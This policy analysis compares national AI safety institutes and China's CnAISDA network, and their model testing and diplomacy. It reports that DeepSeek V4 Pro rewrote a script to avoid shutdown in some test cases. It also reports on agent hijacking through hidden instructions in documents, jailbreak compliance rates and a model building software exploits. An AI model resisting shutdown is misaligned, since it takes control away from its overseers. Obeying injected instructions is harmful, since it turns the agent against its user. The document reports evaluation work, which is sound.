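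CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reflects well on the centre's technical staff, because many of its findings favour the Chinese model. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in the world when it was released in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December. CAISI also tested whether agents based on GLM-5.2 could be hijacked, which means hiding instructions in an email or document so that an agent obeys an attacker instead of its user. None of the publicly known attacks worked. Newly developed attacks showed that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open models, but easier than closed American ones.

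GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, such as requests for help with sabotage, but it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building attacks on known weaknesses in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

CAICT found something similar when it tested agents in early 2026. The agents seldom produced harmful content but often carried out harmful tasks. The two institutions used different tests and answer to very different governments, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a real weakness.

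When CAISI compared GLM-5.2's safeguards with those of American models, it tested the American models as the public gets them, with their extra filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, without any protections that Z.ai may add to its online service. This fairly measures the risk from people who download the model, since they can leave such protections out. It is less informative about the risk from Z.ai's own service, and CAISI acknowledges that testing the service might give different results.

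### Japan's shared secretariat

The Japanese government founded its institute in February 2024. The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry, provides the secretariat. Other participants include the ministries for communications, foreign affairs and defence, and public research institutes such as RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics.

Japan AISI's best-known publications are practical guides. In September 2024 it issued one on which aspects of safety to evaluate and another on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses. It has also worked with NIST to show how Japanese and American guidance correspond, so that a company following one can find the equivalent parts of the other. This is mostly standards work and cooperation, two of the three functions of a safety institute. The institute relies on its participating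 organizations for research.

The Japanese institute began with a few dozen people, far fewer than the British one. Japan's first basic plan for AI, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025, called for strengthening the institute considerably. A larger staff would matter most if it included researchers who test models themselves, because adding posts only in coordination and guidance would leave the institute's work much the same.

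Japan's design lies between the British and Chinese ones. It resembles the British institute in formal status, since the government founded it openly and it has an official home, a head and a permanent office. Its technical work is closer to CnAISDA's because much of the expertise belongs to other institutions.

The Japanese case weakens the argument that institutional rivalry kept China from giving its network a staff. Japan also has strong ministries with overlapping claims to authority over AI, and it gave them a shared secretariat without merging their research institutes. China could do the same by placing a small office at CAICT or Tsinghua and giving the other members seats on a committee. It would first have to decide which ministry would oversee the office, which may be harder.

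### Networks in Canada, France and India

Other countries have also built on existing institutions. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute divides its research between the National Research Council, a government agency, and CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics. France's version, announced in early 2025, links the country's cybersecurity agency, national computer science institute and two other technical bodies without creating a new legal entity. India chose a hub that works with universities and other partners under the government's IndiaAI Mission.

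China's network therefore has a fairly normal design, but its relationship with the government is unusually vague. The Canadian, French and Indian governments announced their institutes themselves and said who would oversee them. China's government has confirmed its support for CnAISDA without naming a responsible ministry or a budget. Beijing could fix this weakness without changing the design, since a network can work well with a clear sponsor.

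### The four countries side by side

| Function | Britain | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | UK AISI's own staff, with grants to outside teams | CAISI, mainly on testing and security | Mostly the participating research institutes | Universities and state-backed laboratories |
| Testing before release | UK AISI, by voluntary agreement | CAISI, by voluntary agreement with at least five developers | Mainly guidance for those who run tests | Compulsory for public chatbots under the CAC, mainly for content |
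| Published tests of frontier risk | UK AISI | CAISI, but no new model reports since July 2026 | Not a main task | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, and partly CAICT |
| Standards | UK AISI contributes methods and free tools | CAISI, with the rest of NIST | Japan AISI's guides | TC260 |
| Contact with foreign institutes | UK AISI | CAISI | Japan AISI | CnAISDA |
| Power to block a release | Not held by UK AISI | Not held by CAISI | Not held by Japan AISI | The CAC, for public services |

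The Chinese state has stronger access to models than the British and American institutes, which is the biggest exception to the common view that China's network is weak by comparison. The CAC's filing process gives the state a right to test public chatbots, which it uses mainly to check content. The British and American institutes have no such right, and they use the access they have to look for more dangerous abilities. Britain would need a new law to give its institute one.

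Companies will share an unreleased model only if they trust the tester to prevent leaks, and a leaked model cannot be recalled. An institute can build one secure facility and vet the people who use it. In a network, each member needs its own facility, or one member has to do the sensitive work for the rest. A company may also be reluctant to show its model to members that build competing ones, such as Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI.

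A single institute is also easier to hold to account. A parliamentary committee could examine the British institute's powers, and members of Congress could ask why the American one had stopped publishing. Those questions made the problems public, though they did not fix anything by themselves. If frontier testing of Chinese models stopped, it would be hard to say which official had to explain why, because CnAISDA has no published duty to test, and CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the universities answer to different authorities.

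Britain's greatest advantage is hiring. Its institute recruits people who have built frontier models and know where a company might overlook a problem, though there is some risk that they will sympathize with their former employers. AI companies pay far more than the government, so the chance to work on unreleased models is probably part of the attraction. Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, but professors must also teach and publish, and universities reward new methods more than careful repetition of old tests.

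No country has made its testers fully independent of developers. The British and American institutes depend on companies for access, which could tempt them to soften criticism. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give more money and support to the centre that tests its models. OpenAI may sincerely want competent oversight, but companies seldom lobby for an examiner they fear. In China, CAICT keeps the companies it tests anonymous, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for its assessment. A legal right of access combined with public funding would reduce testers' dependence on developers, and China already has some of both, but its testers' dependence on the state is harder to remove.

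Political change threatens a stand-alone institute more directly than a network. The American centre has been renamed twice in about sixteen months and lost two directors in one year. The British institute kept its mission when its ministry was broken up, and it now sits closer to the prime minister, which could help it or expose it to the next prime minister's priorities. A Chinese minister could abandon CnAISDA with little effect on research at Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab, but a change in the party's line could affect all eight members at once.

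A network should also offer a wider range of expertise than a single institute. CnAISDA's members include computer scientists, diplomats and industrial policy specialists, and few institutes could employ them all. Britain has achieved much of this breadth through grants and partnerships, though classified knowledge about weapons is harder to obtain that way. The American centre works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, which may make up for some of its small size.

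### The case for each design

Britain's design suits a government that wants to learn what companies have not told it. The institute's researchers can choose their own questions, keep a team together for years and brief the prime minister directly. The design is weakest when a developer refuses to cooperate. It also costs more than the alternatives, although £60 million is small compared with the budgets of the companies the institute tests.

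The American centre benefits from NIST's long experience in measurement. NIST can turn a good test developed there into a guideline that companies and other agencies use, without handing it to another organisation. The centre is also in the same country as the leading developers, which can make cooperation quicker and gives the government more influence over them. These strengths explain how it produced detailed reports on $10 million a year. But such a small office depends heavily on a few people, and the events of 2026 show how quickly it can lose them or stop communicating publicly.

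Japan's approach appeals to countries that mostly use foreign models. Their companies need clear advice on how to check products more than they need another laboratory to study the most advanced systems. A small secretariat can provide this advice and keep the ministries informed. But it would struggle in an emergency that required its own judgement about a new model, because it would have to wait for evidence from a developer or a larger institute.

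The best argument for China's design is that the country already has research groups and a regulator with real power. A new institute might take scarce specialists from laboratories doing useful work, and ministries might fight over it for years. This argument would be stronger if the regulator made more use of the laboratories' findings.

### DeepSeek under American and Chinese tests

American and Chinese testers have both published results on DeepSeek's models, which makes it possible to compare them on one family.

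| Tester | Model | Subject of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | The model complied with 94%, against 8% for American models |
| CAICT and Ant Group | R1 | Sensitive categories in the model's reasoning | Present in 6% of the reasoning |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | General abilities | About eight months behind the leading American models |
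| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Rewriting a script to avoid shutdown | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, 12% with them |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because CAISI and Concordia AI measured different things. CAISI's V4 report covers ability and cost but not safeguards. Concordia AI tested a version dated more than three months later, with questions about misuse and loss of control, so neither result could confirm or refute the other.

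CAISI and Concordia AI both tested resistance to jailbreaks, and their results broadly agree. CAISI found the American models it tested much more resistant than DeepSeek's, and GPT and Claude models also did well on Concordia AI's monitoring platform. Concordia AI has no obvious reason to favor American companies, so its results make CAISI's ranking more believable. They do not confirm the size of the gap, which depends on the jailbreaks and requests used.

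The American and Chinese governments differ most on political content. CAISI faulted models for repeating misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. Chinese content tests, including CAICT's test of R1, look for material that is sensitive under China's rules. Improving a model's score on one country's political test could easily lower its score on the other's. These scores mainly show whether a model fits a country's politics, and they should not be used to judge whether it is dangerous.

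Estimates of DeepSeek's abilities also differ, in this case between CAISI and the developer. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where pupils answer questions of unequal difficulty:

1. It treats each model as a pupil with an unknown ability, θ, and each task as a question with an unknown difficulty, δ.
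2. It assumes that the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time.
3. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five subject areas.
4. It converts the abilities to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

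V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task where V4 Pro would succeed half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time.

The choice of tests explains most of the difference between the eight-month and two-month figures. On a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The science questions are public and may have leaked into V4 Pro's training data. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report.

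CAISI's figure is therefore probably closer to the truth for unfamiliar tasks, even though the officials it answers to would welcome a large gap. Some of its findings have favoured DeepSeek. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro's files are public, so a Chinese laboratory could check the ranking by repeating most of the tests, though not PortBench, because CAISI keeps its tasks private.

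## Whether the network works as a partner for foreign institutes

CnAISDA's founders said it would represent China in dealings with foreign safety institutes, so its record abroad is the fairest way to judge it. In the 22 months since its launch, it has hosted foreign officials and researchers at several meetings. Its public record includes no joint test or signed agreement with a foreign institute. Individual Chinese scientists and institutions have done more. Beijing and Washington discuss AI through ministries.

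### A network of ten, without China

The foreign institutes formed their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Research and testing are among the four priorities in its mission statement. The United States promised the network $11 million, but $3.8 million of that depended on the US aid agency, which had largely stopped functioning by mid-2025, according to Singer and colleagues.

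Members met again in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became the coordinator, and the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists the same ten members as in 2024. The new name drops "safety" and emphasizes measurement, to which CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab have plenty to contribute.

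The institutes had already run joint testing exercises by the time CnAISDA appeared, and DigiChina described China's involvement in them as uncertain. The British announcement credits the network with exchanging knowledge and aligning good practice, but mentions no joint test results. By staying outside, China may therefore be missing a say in the methods more than access to shared data. The network wrote its 2026 guidance on evaluations without a Chinese member, and countries without their own testers may well adopt it.

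Nobody has established why China was absent at the start. DigiChina collected explanations that observers offered in private. Some thought the Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly to create an institute in time. Others suspected the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or that Chinese officials had delayed an announcement because they feared a public snub.

The launch of CnAISDA removed the first of these reasons, yet ten months later the network's membership had not changed. That makes deliberate exclusion more likely but doesn't prove it, because there is no record of China applying or the network refusing. If Beijing wants to join, it can cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which China and the other signatories promised to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

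### Completed work and meetings

Chinese institutions have completed some joint work with foreign partners. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore has collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming. Chinese experts also helped with the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley to survey the scientific evidence, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. Zeng Yi's Beijing institute contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, alongside experts from an Arab technology organisation and a Brazilian university.

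| Activity | Who took part from China | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming with Singapore | BAAI | Joint testing |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 and 2026 | Government nominees, Tsinghua scientists, Concordia AI | Two published reports |
| Shanghai Consensus, July 2025 | Leading scientists | A signed statement |
| World Internet Conference framework | Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and others | A published text |
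| Contacts with UK AISI | Beijing-AISI and others | Meetings |
| Events in Paris and Shanghai, 2025–26 | CnAISDA | Meetings and CnAISDA's own initiative |

The red-teaming with Singapore is the only entry in which a Chinese institution and a foreign government tested AI together. Singapore's partner was BAAI, a member of CnAISDA, rather than CnAISDA itself, so the case mainly shows that a member can work with a foreign government without the network's help.

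The *International AI Safety Report* has the most official involvement. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its expert panel, and the published list includes China but not the United States. UK AISI staff worked in the secretariat, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. So people from the British institute and China's safety community have already produced a long technical document together.

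But this commits the Chinese government to very little. The panel gave only technical feedback, the writers had full control of the content, and the report makes no policy recommendations. The list of contributors gives Yao's affiliation as Tsinghua and does not mention CnAISDA. Chinese analysts do use the report. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank, cited it when arguing that managing AI risks had become a global problem.

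Joint statements by scientists are easier to produce because the signatories speak only for themselves. Concordia AI reports that the Shanghai Consensus came from a dialogue on the sidelines of WAIC and called for red lines and for research on AI that is safe by design. Several of the Chinese scientists who sign such statements also advise their government, so the statements may influence policy, but a foreign institute could not use them to hold a Chinese developer to any commitment.

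CnAISDA's own record consists of meetings. The most substantial was its July 2026 workshop in Shanghai, where participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards, according to Tsinghua AIIG. Recognition would let a Chinese developer use one set of test results in several markets. It would also require each side to trust the other's testers, and laboratories usually build that trust by running the same test and comparing scores.

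Something close to this has happened without any agreement. Singer (2026) recounts in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. Both organisations publish much of their work, so each can check its findings against the other's. But publication cannot replace joint work on the most dangerous subjects, because responsible testers keep those details private.

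### BAAI and the Entity List

BAAI is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The listing does not forbid conversation, and published research generally falls outside the rules. But a joint test might involve unpublished software or private test questions, and few American officials would want to justify sending either to BAAI.

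The network model makes this problem worse. An American institute could work with Tsinghua and leave BAAI out, but if it worked with CnAISDA as a whole, it would have to consider whether the material it shared might reach all eight members.

Removing BAAI from the list would not by itself make American cooperation possible. Singer and colleagues also point to proposed US legislation that would restrict AI research with China. The list matters less to partners such as Singapore, which is one reason smaller countries may be more promising first partners for CnAISDA than the United States.

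### What testers can safely share

A good safety test can also help people misuse a model. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to culture a pathogen is useful to its developer, but it is just as useful to an attacker until the developer fixes the model. Many American policymakers therefore worry that technical cooperation would improve China's military or cyber abilities.

Singer thinks the two countries can discuss testing methods without revealing the content of the tests. They could discuss whom to recruit for a red team and how to structure its attempts to make a model misbehave. They should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge of fields like biology that could add to the danger. Singer also wants AI companies to help draw the line, since they know best which details would give away their intellectual property.

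This seems workable for general methods, but it leaves out some of the most useful cooperation. Two institutes that compare only procedures cannot find out whether they would reach the same verdict on the same model. They could find out by each testing an open model with its own private questions and exchanging only the overall scores. This would not work for unreleased models, because one side would have to give the other access.

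Suspicion is greatest over access to models. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a system's safety properly without access to it, and Asia Society notes that Washington can easily read this as a request for sensitive American technology. Beijing, meanwhile, sees the close relations between American AI companies and their government as a merger of the laboratories with the national security state.

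Chinese experts have reservations too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but only if they are reciprocal. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai warns that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review systems that the United States designs alone. CAISI's mandate to assess Chinese models and report on their shortcomings has probably not reassured anyone who shares this concern.

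Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be the easiest subjects to start with, because neither government wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. It expects cyber risks to be harder, given American complaints about Chinese hacking and about companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. But China's technical bodies still seem poorly placed to run classified tests.

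### Who can answer for the Chinese state

Officials outside CnAISDA also speak for China on AI. The foreign ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke alongside the UN's deputy secretary-general at a conference in Xi'an in August, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). A vice premier has led the recent talks with Washington.

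If a foreign institute discovered that a chatbot available in China could help people make a nerve agent, CnAISDA's members could repeat the test and judge whether the finding was sound, and the CAC could take the service offline. A formal message between governments would probably go through the foreign ministry, which, as Asia Society points out, lacks the rank to direct the CAC and the expertise to assess the risk. CnAISDA's founding initiative does not explain how a warning would get from its members to the CAC.

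A national institute would solve only part of this problem. CAISI, for example, also has to get its test results to someone with more power. But it has a clear place in a government department, so foreign institutes know whose view it represents.

American reluctance also partly explains why CnAISDA has worked so little with foreign institutes. Asia Society found that US officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that both attended. No change to CnAISDA's design would have produced joint work with the United States if US officials did not want it. CnAISDA's record with Britain and Singapore is better evidence of its own limits, because both countries had shown interest in Chinese institutions before CnAISDA existed.

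### The government channel, from Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

This description is a little too simple. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, but the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT also took part, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team. Asia Society considers them generalists and thinks neither side brought the technical expertise the subject needed. The American officials probably knew technology policy well but didn't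 test models themselves.

The Geneva talks produced no joint statement or project. Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. If that is right, the Chinese position had changed considerably since the Geneva talks.

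The talks that followed were part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for trade talks with the United States, met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

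Five days after New York, at the end of Xi's summit with Trump in the United States, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both governments had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), says "AI".

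An incident channel needs technical staff. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, had warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. To prevent that, someone would have to examine the system's behaviour quickly and explain it to officials on both sides. CnAISDA's members have people who could do this. Xiao had also proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about incidents, so the September agreement met one of her requests, although Bessent had been pressing for the same thing.

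Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent's summary in an interview is weaker evidence than a published text. It is also unclear whether the two governments held the session of their regular dialogue planned for November.

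None of these accounts names CnAISDA as a participant. The Chinese bodies they name are the foreign ministry and four other agencies in 2024, and He Lifeng's trade team and the commerce ministry in 2026. CnAISDA's member institutions may well advise some of these bodies, but they do so as individual institutions and would continue if CnAISDA closed.

The accounts of the New York talks do not name anyone from CAISI either, so being a network does not by itself explain CnAISDA's absence. Both governments have so far treated AI as a matter for senior politicians and trade negotiators. Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years, which could eventually include a separate channel for technical evaluation. It will be watching to see whether Zeng Yi is on the Chinese team. Zeng would bring expertise, but his institute in Beijing is not a member of CnAISDA.

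### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body China had proposed two months earlier, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. Xi promoted WAICO at a regional summit that November, and it came into being in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 member countries.

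WAICO has the formal status that CnAISDA lacks. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system. That is somewhat at odds with China's usual position that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, which a foreign ministry spokesman stated as recently as 28 September, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN secretary-general's presence at the signing presumably helped Beijing present WAICO as compatible with that position.

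The early promises around WAICO were mostly about development. In his speech at the same conference, Xi offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union. He also promised to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather warning system, China Economic Review reports. The conference chair's statement endorsed WAICO and also called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). But none of these announcements gives WAICO testers or a programme of evaluations.

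CnAISDA carried on as before. Two days after WAICO's founding, it held its workshop, which drew people from several countries in the network of safety institutes. None of WAICO's named founders belongs to that network.

The prediction has been wrong about CnAISDA's function, at least for the first five months, but it was right about the government's priorities. WAICO received a treaty-style signing, Xi's support and a place in China's diplomacy, none of which CnAISDA has had. The prediction could still come true if WAICO sets up a technical department and staffs it from Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT. Such a department would have a clearer mandate than CnAISDA, but the institutes in London and Washington might find it harder to work with, because Russia is a member of WAICO and the British and American governments are not known to be.
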